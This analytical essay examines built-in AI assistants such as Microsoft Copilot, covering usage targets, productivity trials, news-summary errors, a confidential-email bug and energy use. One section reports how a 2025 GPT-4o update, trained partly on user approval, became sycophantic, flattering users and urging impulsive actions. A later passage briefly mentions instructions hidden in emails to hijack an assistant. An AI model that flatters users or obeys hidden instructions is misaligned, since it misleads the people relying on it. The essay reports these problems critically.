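The memo is better documented than the figure attached to it. Holmes and Woo, who had seen the 1,200-word text, first reported it in *Microsoft Memo Details AI App Overhaul to 'Earn the Right to Exist'*. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Merges Enterprise and Consumer Copilot Apps* dates that report to 2 July 2026. Andreou told staff that Microsoft would merge its home and business Copilot apps, cut features that people didn't want and add new agents at extra cost. GeekWire's *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps* (2026) gives the fuller wording, that Copilot had to "earn and respect the right to exist" with customers.

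The phrase is unusual for a product already in the toolbar of nearly every office, because it implies that being installed is different from being wanted. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race*, Andreou also wrote that Copilot should be "optimized for outcomes" and that the team had "stripped out what wasn't working", including Copilot Podcasts and Copilot Labs. Microsoft chose those two at least partly because few people used them, so engagement metrics guided the cuts. That is a sensible use of the metrics, because low use is stronger evidence than high use. They become a problem when a company wants them to rise.

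### Targets for product teams

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Most people now know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

An assistant's weekly users include people it helps and people it doesn't. When nobody has a stake in the total, the number of people it doesn't help may stay fairly steady, in which case the total rises and falls with the number it does help. But when a team has a target for the total, both kinds of user count equally towards it, and users the assistant doesn't help are usually easier to add.

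Suppose a team has three months to either improve the assistant's answers or move its button next to one that people press all day. Better answers would bring in 20,000 more weekly users, 15,000 of whom would benefit. Moving the button would bring in 60,000, of whom 5,000 would benefit. A target for weekly users favours moving the button. Without any cheating, the team would add three times as many users but help only a third as many people.

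Few adoption targets for built-in assistants become public, and most that do come from leaks. One concerns Scout, a Microsoft agent that runs continuously and works across Teams and Outlook. Vibes' *Speed at all costs* (2026), a page that the AI model Claude compiled from press reports, cites a 404 Media article about a planning document that listed "Make people addicted" as phase one. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella called this a non-goal. The document may reflect one employee's enthusiasm, so it is weak evidence of what the company intended.

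The clearest example of a numerical target involves ChatGPT, a standalone chatbot. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) reported that Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and circulated goals that included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. A team can meet a goal like that by improving answers or by sending more reminders to come back, and the user count doesn't distinguish between the two.

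Companies don't make every product decision to meet usage targets. Microsoft began removing Copilot buttons from Notepad and other programs, though it must have known that people would open Copilot somewhat less often as a result.

Microsoft also now bills businesses for some Copilot features by consumption, in credits, on top of the price per seat. More use of these features directly brings in more revenue, which gives Microsoft a stronger motive to encourage it. But customers who pay for each task have more reason to ask whether it was worth the money than those who have already paid for a licence. Nadella told investors in October that he did not want customers "token-maxxing", or using as much AI as possible regardless of results, because "that doesn't serve anybody's purpose".

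However, the customer's check works only if the customer is attentive. Microsoft planned to turn on consumption billing by default from 1 December 2026 for its Copilot Business licences, which are for companies with up to 300 seats. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month. Resellers can set it to zero, but a small firm that never looks at the setting agrees by default to pay for extra use.

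### Targets for staff

Microsoft supplies a Copilot Dashboard to any business with an Office subscription, so that employers can see whether staff use their licences. It covers all employees who have a Copilot licence, and employers with at least 50 licences can also see benchmarks. An export that is on by default provides six months of weekly figures for each user, with names removed (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft suggests using it to analyse adoption and to decide who needs a licence. Microsoft says it also tracks its own employees' weekly and daily use by role, organisation and region, and surveys them about the tool.

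Usage figures become targets when managers tell people what the numbers should be. An employer could also use the same data without setting a target, for example to stop paying for licences that nobody wants. ACORD's report gives the organisation an "AI Adoption Score" of 70 out of 100 and describes use on 21 or more days out of 28 as "the target behavior". A full-time employee with weekends off works about 20 days in that period, so someone who used Copilot every working day would still miss the target. The report also mentions that one colleague, whom it doesn't name, hadn't used Copilot at all. In an office of 93 people, others could probably guess who it was.

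Other employers have gone further:

- In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, published a memo that called reflexive use of AI "a baseline expectation" and added questions about it to performance reviews. Teams that wanted to hire also had to explain why AI couldn't do the work.
- A memo to Microsoft's developer division that year said that using AI was no longer optional and should inform performance reviews, according to a Business Insider report that Vibes cites. Vibes also cites a New York Times article from November 2026 about a Microsoft employee whose stock award was cut partly over AI experimentation.
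- Brian Armstrong, who runs Coinbase, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had given engineers until the end of the week to sign up for AI coding tools, and had fired some who didn't and had no good reason.
- Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked their progress, the Financial Times reported in February 2026.

Coinbase only required engineers to sign up, which they could do in minutes and then forget about. Amazon has a weekly active-user target, which a developer can meet by making one trivial request a week.

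Ranking staff by tokens creates a stronger incentive. Tokens are fragments of text, often parts of words, and AI companies use them to measure and bill a language model's work. In April 2026 The Information reported that a Meta employee had built an internal leaderboard ranking colleagues by token use. The employee soon took it down. A programmer who fixes a bug with one request of 5,000 tokens would rank far below one who lets an agent struggle through 500,000, so such a list can directly reward waste. Encouraging token use can also be expensive. In August 2026 *Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for* (Moore, 2026) reported that Microsoft had introduced new limits on its engineers' token use, a little over a year after its developer division had said that AI was not optional.

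#### The case for a push

Managers have a serious reason to set these targets, because a new tool often makes people slower before it makes them faster. An employee might need five hours to learn where an assistant is reliable and how to phrase a request, then save 15 minutes a week and recover that time after 20 weeks. If the manager judges employees on this week's output, they may sensibly never start, although both they and the manager would be better off within the year. Lütke makes a version of this argument in his memo when he says that using AI well is a skill people acquire by using it a lot.

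If one person works out how to get a reliable summary of a contract, the whole team can copy the method, but only that person spends time on the failed attempts. Without encouragement, people will therefore experiment too little. The search-engine experiment described earlier supports this, since far more people chose Bing after being paid to try it than when they were simply asked.

This argument justifies requiring a fair trial, perhaps with paid time to learn and a colleague to help, but it doesn't justify a permanent target. Once everyone has had the trial, use ought to differ between people because their jobs differ. A lawyer who has found that checking the assistant's citations takes longer than looking them up is right to stop using it. A manager who then insists on 80% is overruling the judgement that the trial was meant to inform. The target also makes it harder to learn from the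 trial, because it gives people who find the tool useless a reason to keep opening it.

Employers' targets then affect the usage figures that sellers publish. When Microsoft reports that customers now reach 80% monthly use within days, this may be partly because Copilot has improved and partly because more managers are watching the dashboard. The published figures don't show how much each contributed, so an employer deciding whether to buy may mistake use that other employers required for evidence of demand.

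### When the signal trains the model

A usage target can influence what the model says, as well as where the buttons go and how people behave. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear.

Developers refine a language model by scoring its answers, using what are called reward signals, and adjusting it to produce more answers that score well. For its ChatGPT update of 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes in the update, had weakened the main reward signal, which had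 been limiting flattery.

The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

A thumbs-up records approval and not just use, so it is not strictly an engagement metric. Engagement became relevant at the next step, when OpenAI decided whether to release the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people in the trial were also more likely to come back to the new version daily. The version that flattered people therefore did better on daily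 active users.

OpenAI said it would test future models for sycophancy before release, and would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when its numerical tests looked good. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in tests designed to provoke them. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, but restored it to paying customers within days because so many people complained. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

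Later research suggests that the gap between what users approve of and what benefits them goes beyond one faulty update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues had people talk to either a flattering or a more neutral model about personal conflicts. Those who got the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. A company that chose between the two models by ratings or retention would therefore choose the flattering one.

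The danger is smaller for an assistant that writes spreadsheet formulas, because a wrong formula eventually produces a wrong total, however pleasing the explanation. It is greater when people ask for an opinion on a draft, a plan or a dispute with a colleague. Companies that build assistants on another company's model, as Microsoft has largely done with OpenAI's, also inherit whatever that model learned from its own users' approval.

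### Measures closer to benefit

Satisfaction is the easiest measure to add to a count of use. Microsoft said in July that Copilot's satisfaction scores had doubled over three quarters, and in October that they had improved by nearly another 20%. The gains are presumably real, but a score that doubled can't have started above half of its maximum, or above about 42% if both statements refer to the same score. Microsoft has not said what the score is now. The deeper weakness is that people can be pleased with an answer that does them no good, as GPT-4o showed. The scores may also leave out people who gave up on the assistant.

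A company can instead measure what people do with the output, such as how many suggestions a writer keeps, how many are still there a week later, and how many the writer deletes and rewrites by hand. The share of suggestions kept is harder to inflate with a bigger button, since accidental openings would lower it. But a tired employee may keep a mediocre paragraph, and a reader may get all they needed from a summary without keeping any of it. Tracking a document for a week also means monitoring people's writing more closely than many would like.

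Counting finished tasks comes closer still to measuring how useful an assistant is. *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* describes an agent that handles personnel work inside Microsoft, and counts a run as successful only if it consistently meets every criterion in a set written by people. An assistant can't do well on such a test just by being popular. But a team that knows the tasks and criteria can improve its assistant on those tasks and no others.

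The same article argues that companies should stop counting licences and look for measurable changes in the work, but its own examples show how hard it is to attribute such changes to an assistant. Microsoft reports that one group of its sales staff brought in 9.4% more revenue per person, but according to a footnote, the comparison was with colleagues who made little use of Copilot. Salespeople who take up new tools may already have been more energetic.

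As with default settings, a randomised experiment removes that problem. The company can compare speed, errors and retention between people with the assistant and people without it. This comparison doesn't count weekly users, so the product team gains nothing from an unwanted button, and the results show whether the button slows people down. The experiment takes months and requires many people, and the company may have replaced the model by the time it ends. It also misses benefits that depend on a whole team using the tool together, unless the company assigns entire teams to each group. And since the company runs the experiment on its own users, it can publish the result when the assistant does well and withhold it when it doesn't.

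## Quality: what users gain and what they must put up with

An employer who runs such an experiment has to decide what counts as success. People who say that a built-in assistant "works" may mean that users like it, that it saves time, that it improves the result, or that the gain outweighs the effort of checking its output, and an assistant can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

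*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Some customer-service agents got an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested replies. Their chats became shorter and customers gave them higher ratings. But the researchers' objective measure of quality, how often customers had to contact customer service again, barely changed, so there was no sign that the agents solved more problems.

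### How checking eats into the saving

Suppose an assistant summarises long email threads. Let s be the minutes that a good summary saves compared with reading the thread, and let k be the minutes the reader spends checking each summary. A bad summary costs r minutes on top of what reading the thread would have taken. If a share p of the summaries are good, the average gain per summary is

p × s − k − (1 − p) × r

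The reader has to check every summary, because the bad ones look like the good ones. Suppose that checking a summary takes k minutes, a good summary saves s minutes before the checking time is subtracted, and a bad one loses r minutes on top of the checking time. If a share p of the summaries are good, the average time saved per summary is ps − (1 − p)r − k. The assistant saves time overall only if this is above zero, which means that p must be greater than (k + r) / (s + r).

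The table works through ten summaries, with invented numbers. A good summary saves ten minutes and a bad one costs five.

| Good summaries | Minutes to check each | Saved on good ones | Spent checking | Lost on bad ones | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 3 | 80 | 30 | 10 | +40 minutes |
| 5 of 10 | 3 | 50 | 30 | 25 | −5 minutes |
| 8 of 10 | 8 | 80 | 80 | 10 | −10 minutes |

The assistant is equally accurate in the first and last rows. In the last row, though, the thread might contain the terms of a contract, so the reader goes through most of the original to check. The assistant needs to be right 53% of the time to break even when checking takes three minutes, and 87% of the time when it takes eight. If checking takes ten minutes, even an assistant that never makes a mistake saves no time, unless the reader knows that it never makes one and can skip the check.

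People can also skip the check. Suppose one summary in 20 is wrong, checking all 20 takes an hour, and dealing with the bad one takes another five minutes. Checking saves time only if the mistake would otherwise have taken up more than 65 minutes. But a person who passes a summary on and will not have to deal with any mistakes in it has little reason to check it, even when checking would save the office time overall.

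The sum covers time but not quality. Someone who takes as long to write an email with the assistant as without it, but writes a clearer one, has still gained something.

### Copilot in the office

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on time. It reports a randomised trial of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers got Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft's programs recorded how both groups spent their time over six months. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft.

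Workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of nearly 12, and replied to about as many conversations as before. They spent just as long in meetings, although they used Copilot most in Teams, where the meetings took place. They also finished about as many documents. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email on their own, whereas shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. The typical worker in the trial had only one close colleague with a licence.

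The 1.3 hours is an average over everyone who received a licence, including the one in ten who never used it. For people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimate is 3.6 hours, or 31% of their email time. This estimate is calculated as if only these regular users saved time, so it is too high if occasional users saved time too.

There are two reasons for caution even about the smaller figure. The programs timed how long people had emails open in Outlook, so someone who read a summary of their inbox in a separate Copilot window may have seemed to save more time than they did. The researchers also could not see what anyone wrote, so they could not tell whether replies got better or worse. Still, 1.3 hours a week is more than five and a half hours a month, and at $20 an hour, Copilot's $30 monthly licence pays for itself if a little over a quarter of that time is really free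 for other work.

The British government's trial was larger, but its evidence is weaker. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 public employees in 12 organisations over the last three months of 2024. In a survey towards the end, 7,115 of them reported that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The researchers calculated this from the midpoint of each answer range, counting "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. The lowest option was "none or less than 5 minutes", so nobody could report that Copilot had slowed them down. Nearly two-thirds of those with licences did not answer, and the survey had no comparison group. Still, 82% of respondents said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it.

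The Department for Work and Pensions, one of the participating organisations, later surveyed 1,716 staff who had Copilot and 2,535 who did not (*An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, 2026). After adjusting for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and keenness on AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Users also rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. The licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, who may have differed from other staff in ways the adjustments missed. The results also rely on self-reports from both groups.

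The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covered fewer people in more detail. The department gave out 1,000 licences from October 2024, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to staff picked at random. It analysed diaries in which 300 of these users listed every task they had used Copilot for in one week, how long each took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. They also recorded whether they had used the result and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. If either answer was no, the department counted all the time spent on the task as a loss.

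| Task | Hours saved, as reported | After counting unused output as a loss | After also counting extra tasks as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Making presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Generating images no longer seems to save an hour and a half once the calculation includes the pictures that nobody used or needed. The last column understates the saving, though, because it treats every extra task as worthless. If a civil servant used Copilot to attempt a useful analysis that she would never have tried alone, that column counts her time as wasted. The true saving probably lies between the last two columns.

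The department found no solid evidence that the time saved made its staff more productive, though it had not designed the study to look for that. Colleagues without Copilot did not notice any improvement. Some users spent the saved time on more demanding work, and others used it to take a walk at lunchtime.

### Why reports and measurements disagree

The department also watched six staff with Copilot and five without it do short tasks while sharing their screens. An analyst then marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

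| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot, out of 5 | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

People reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis. But when the department timed the work, those who used it were slower and made more mistakes, though with so few people, one poor spreadsheet user could account for the Excel result.

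One reason reported time savings can be wrong is that people know roughly how long a task took but have to guess how long it would have taken without the assistant. They may judge this by effort. Editing a draft is less tiring than starting from a blank page, so it can feel quicker even when it takes as long. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought they had been faster.

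Some of the burden also comes later or falls on other people, so the diaries don't record it. A user can't subtract the time needed to fix a mistake she hasn't noticed from the time saved. In the department's diaries, 22% of people said they had come across false or misleading information from Copilot and 43% said they had not. The second group may have used Copilot for safer tasks or missed the errors.

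In other cases the report and the measurement are both right, because they concern different things. People who made slides with Copilot did finish nearly eight minutes sooner, but their slides were much less accurate, which a question about time would not show.

Self-reports still have some value. Dillon and colleagues measured a saving of 1.3 hours a week on email alone, or about 16 minutes a day, so the total of 26 minutes a day that people reported in the cross-government trial is plausible. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but together they make it likely that Copilot saved the average licence holder some minutes a day. They are much weaker evidence that the work was as good as without it.

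### Do newer models change this?

All four evaluations tested Copilot before spring 2025, and language models have improved a lot since then. Nobody appears to have published a trial like Dillon's with the assistants available in late 2026. This year's studies add to the older evidence more than they overturn it.

Anand (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. Those with the model did better on average, but some gained far more than others. Their skill at getting useful answers out of the model, filtering them and verifying them predicted who would gain, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. Giving people maps of the main concepts narrowed the gap. In the email example, the share of good answers and the time needed to check them therefore depend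 on the user as well as the model.

*Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) surveyed scientific and administrative staff twice about Microsoft 365 Copilot. Both groups rated the quality of its output above the middle of the scale. The scientists gave lower ratings at first, but by the second survey the difference was no longer statistically significant. These ratings are evidence that staff like Copilot's output, but they are a weaker test of its quality than the blind marking at the Department for Business and Trade.

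In the most recent measurements of work, Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, for five weeks in the summer of 2026. Engineers made only about 10% more commits (saved sets of code changes) in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. This figure misses some of the benefit, because engineers also used the AI agents for research and planning, which may never lead to a commit. It is also a correlation, since the engineers chose how much to use the agents. Still, it shows that a heavy user's token consumption is a poor measure of their output, even with recent models.

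METR, the research group whose earlier trial found that AI slowed developers down, tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that AI was probably speeding developers up, but that it could no longer measure by how much. Many developers were unwilling to do tasks without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. Their reluctance is a good sign of how much they value the tools, but it makes it harder to check whether the tools are as useful as they think.

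Better models give good answers more often, which raises the net gain, but they also make each check less likely to find a mistake. If one summary in 100 is wrong, checking all of them at three minutes each takes five hours. Few people will do that, and for most emails it isn't worth the time. As mistakes become rarer, the total harm from them falls, but readers will miss a larger share of those that remain. Users then need to know which few answers are worth checking, and a general warning that AI may make mistakes doesn't help them identify those.

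### Work that lands on colleagues

Sometimes one person uses an assistant and another has to check its output. BetterUp, an American coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab popularised the word "workslop" for this problem. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* defines it as AI-generated content that "looks good, but lacks substance". In September 2025 they surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States, 40% of whom said they had received some in the past month. Each case took them about two hours to deal with. According to Fortune (2025), just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from people above them. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* adds that 53% admitted sending it at least some of the time.

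BetterUp has an interest in the result. The page presenting the findings also promotes its "Human Transformation Platform", which the company says turns spending on AI into better performance. The survey relied on recipients to judge whether work was AI-generated and whether it was poor, and people may be quick to blame AI for a bad report from a colleague they already distrust.

The headline cost is $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 staff. The researchers calculated this from the time and salaries people reported, counting all of the nearly two hours that a recipient spends on each case. But a BetterUp researcher told AB, the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, that this was only about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. Counting only those extra 20 minutes reduces the cost to about $32 a month for each affected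 employee, or roughly $1.5 million a year for the company.

That figure also leaves out the time the sender saved. If someone saves an hour on a report by using AI and a colleague loses 20 minutes as a result, their employer still gains 40 minutes overall. The colleague is still right to complain, because nobody consulted them.

The complaint is common in other research. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or about 19%, said AI moved work to the recipient when the sender didn't review or edit its output. One was furious with colleagues who sent AI-generated text with a request to verify it. Another objected to people who answered questions by forwarding an AI's reply, because the person asking had probably tried an AI already. Respondents also became wary of later work from the same people. This loss of trust can last after the extra work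 is done, and BetterUp's dollar figures don't include it. Rowe and colleagues found that complaints on Reddit about employers adopting AI too early grew steadily.

Some senders do extra work to avoid such reactions. One speaker quoted in *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of AI and appearances at work, improves AI-written reports by removing the filler. The speaker also makes changes that don't improve the reports, replacing words he or she wouldn't normally use and sometimes adding a grammatical error so that colleagues know a person was involved.

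An assistant inside the email program probably increases this kind of work. Writing a long message used to take longer than reading it, which discouraged people from sending too many. A button that writes the message in seconds removes that restraint.

### News summaries and search answers

At work, somebody usually reads the assistant's output before acting on it, but consumer features often save time only if people don't check. Apple Intelligence, for example, condensed several notifications from an app into a line or two on the iPhone's lock screen. In December 2024, iPhone owners read in a summary under the BBC's name that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had shot himself. This was false, and the BBC complained. The next month, another summary named Luke Littler the world darts champion before he had played the final. Apple then withdrew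 the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Later in 2025 it brought them back with a warning and let users choose separately whether to turn them on for those apps.

Readers can check such a summary only by opening the story, so it saves them time only if they trust it. The false headline also harmed the BBC, because it carried the BBC's name even though the BBC had not written it and could not correct it.

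The broadest test of assistants on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and assessed about 3,000 answers. Of these, 45% had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

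The 20% figure is the better guide to how often a reader would come away misinformed, and it is still high. But the broadcasters who marked the answers have a stake in how AI companies use their journalism, and they hold news to unusually high standards. News also changes quickly, which makes it harder for a language model than most office tasks, so Copilot and Gemini may make fewer mistakes with a spreadsheet. The answers date from the middle of 2025, and both assistants' error rates may have changed since then.

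AI Overviews have improved since then. In April 2026, the New York Times published a test by Oumi, a start-up, which ran a standard set of factual questions through Google's search engine. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to a newer model. At 91%, a person who reads one summary a day would see a wrong answer about every 11 days. Google objected, reasonably, that the questions did not resemble what people really search for, so the error rate on ordinary searches could be higher or lower.

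Most of those people would not find out from the sources, because users rarely open them. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a search produced an AI summary, they clicked on a link inside it only 1% of the time. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those searches, compared with 15% of searches without a summary. The two sets of searches differed, since Google shows summaries more often for questions, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap between 8% and 15%.

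Google interprets this behaviour more favourably. It says that people who get AI Overviews are more satisfied with their results and search more often, and that the remaining clicks are of higher quality because people are less likely to return straight to the results. Getting an answer without opening a page does save time. But Google has not published the data behind its claim about satisfaction, and Agarwal and Sen's experiment does not support it, since people without AI Overviews were just as satisfied with Google. The experiment's two weeks may have been too short for a difference to appear. More frequent searching can be a good or a bad sign.

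### Confidential emails in Copilot's answers

A built-in assistant can also fail in a different way because it has access to people's files. People who use a chatbot on a separate website decide what to paste into it, whereas Copilot can search a user's mailbox and documents by itself. This makes it useful for questions such as what a client agreed to in March, but it also means that employers rely on software rules to keep it away from material it should not access.

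One of those rules failed early in 2026. Organisations can label an email as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. Because of a fault in Microsoft's code, Copilot Chat did not apply the policy to messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and could include their contents in its answers. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and by 10 February it was rolling out a fix.

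Microsoft told ITPro, for its article *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". The users had written the emails themselves, so Copilot did not show one employee's messages to another. No account of the fault describes anyone being harmed by it.

But the organisations had asked for more than keeping strangers out. They had set Copilot to ignore these messages, perhaps because a contract or a court required it, and Copilot processed them anyway. A confidential detail in an assistant's answer can also spread further than it would in an old email, since the user may paste the answer into a report without remembering where the detail came from. Office365ITPros also questions how Microsoft tests its software, because confidential messages are often in Sent Items and checking that folder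 seems an easy test. For at least part of the period between the first report and the fix, administrators would have seen that their policy was switched on and had no reason to doubt that it was working.

Copilot can also expose information when it works as designed. As the Government Digital Service explains, it can retrieve anything the user has permission to open, and in many organisations people have permission to open files they shouldn't have access to. Before Copilot, those files were safe mainly because people didn't know where to find them.

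Microsoft has since given administrators more control. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a setting, still in preview in August, that stops Copilot from drawing on emails from outside the organisation or from untrusted senders. This is useful because an outsider can hide instructions to an assistant in an ordinary-looking message. The setting is off by default. Turning it on for everyone in a company would make Copilot much less helpful to staff who spend all day corresponding with customers, so there is a case for leaving the decision to each organisation.

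### One feature, two users

People who seek out an assistant tend to get more from it than the average user would. They choose tasks it handles well, and often know enough about those tasks to spot a bad answer quickly. People who are shown the same feature without asking for it have chosen neither to use it nor what to use it for, and may also have to take extra steps to get past it.

The Department for Business and Trade gave some of its Copilot licences to people who had not volunteered, so its pilot is an unusual test of how much volunteering matters. These people were about as satisfied with Copilot as the volunteers, which is encouraging for companies that want to give assistants to everyone. However, fewer than one in five of them returned a usable diary, compared with about one in three volunteers. Staff who had no use for Copilot may not have bothered to write about it.

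Views of Copilot differed between groups of staff, so a single average for the whole department would not describe them well. The most clearly enthusiastic staff had particular needs. Neurodivergent staff were more likely than others to recommend Copilot, and one with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said it had "levelled the playing field". People who spoke English as a second language said it helped them write more professionally. Staff in legal and policy jobs found it less suitable, because every word of a legal text has to be right and checking a draft takes about as long as writing one.

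An AI assistant sometimes helps one person in a meeting and burdens another. The benefit to one civil servant with a hearing disability was worth more than most of the savings in this section. This person had found meetings exhausting because missing a sentence could mean losing the thread. With Copilot's transcript and summary, they could take a sip of water without worrying and felt able to contribute more.

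The same notes can become the official record of a discussion that colleagues never agreed to have summarised. A project lead in *The Fabricated Front* points out that the AI could fail to record who was supposed to do what. Notes may also encourage people to skip meetings, leaving fewer who can say when the notes are wrong. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, workers with Copilot were only about half a percentage point more likely to arrive late or leave early. These problems don't justify taking the transcript away from the person who needs it. The organiser could let that person have it during the meeting, and ask everyone mentioned in the notes to correct them before they become the record.

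## Energy use when AI runs without being asked

People who scroll past an AI summary don't have to check it, but a model has already used electricity to write it. A company that waits for people to press a button spends energy only on the answers they request. A company that shows answers automatically also spends energy on the ones nobody wanted. A rough estimate of the total needs only three numbers:

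yearly energy = requests × share that trigger AI × energy per answer

The energy a search engine uses for AI answers depends on the number of searches, the share of searches that get an AI answer, and the energy used per answer. The number of searches depends mostly on how often people need to look something up, and the energy per answer depends on the model, the chips and the length of the answer. The default setting changes the share of searches that get an AI answer.

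A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion watt-hours. Google counts over five trillion searches a year, or nearly 14 billion a day. The table below assumes five trillion searches a year and 0.24 Wh per answer, which is the figure Google measured for its Gemini app. The 2% figure is invented.

| When the model runs | Share of searches | Energy per year |
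|---|---|---|
| When the user clicks for an answer | 2% | 0.02 TWh |
| When Google decides an answer would help | 42% | 0.5 TWh |
| On every search | 100% | 1.2 TWh |

People make the same searches and get the same kind of answer in all three rows, but energy use in the second row is 21 times that in the first.

The 42% comes from the real searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Other researchers got very different shares because they tried different searches. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending American queries in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. Queries phrased as questions triggered one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other queries. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports 81% for a set of test queries in the United States and 65% in Germany. Google chooses which searches get an Overview, using criteria it does not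 publish, so it controls the middle term for everyone except people who use an AI-free search option.

The formula gives gross energy use. It doesn't subtract the energy a good summary may save by sparing someone three more searches and several page loads.

### How much energy an answer uses

The most detailed measurement is in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), by Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, who all work at Google. They found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, about as much as a 100-watt television uses in just under nine seconds. They measured the power drawn by the machines running Gemini, included standby machines and the overhead for cooling, and divided the total by the number of prompts.

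They also calculated a second figure, 0.10 Wh, using a narrower method that resembles earlier studies.

| Where the energy goes | Full method | Narrow method |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | Left out |
| Machines on standby | 0.02 Wh | Left out |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh | Left out |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | 0.10 Wh |

The narrow method counts only the AI chips, and only in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt, so even its figure for the chips is lower than the full method's. The full method is the better guide to Google's electricity use because it also counts the rest of the machine, which the chips need to answer a prompt.

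Neither figure includes the energy used by model training, the user's phone or laptop, or networks outside Google's data centres. Both cover only text prompts, not images or video.

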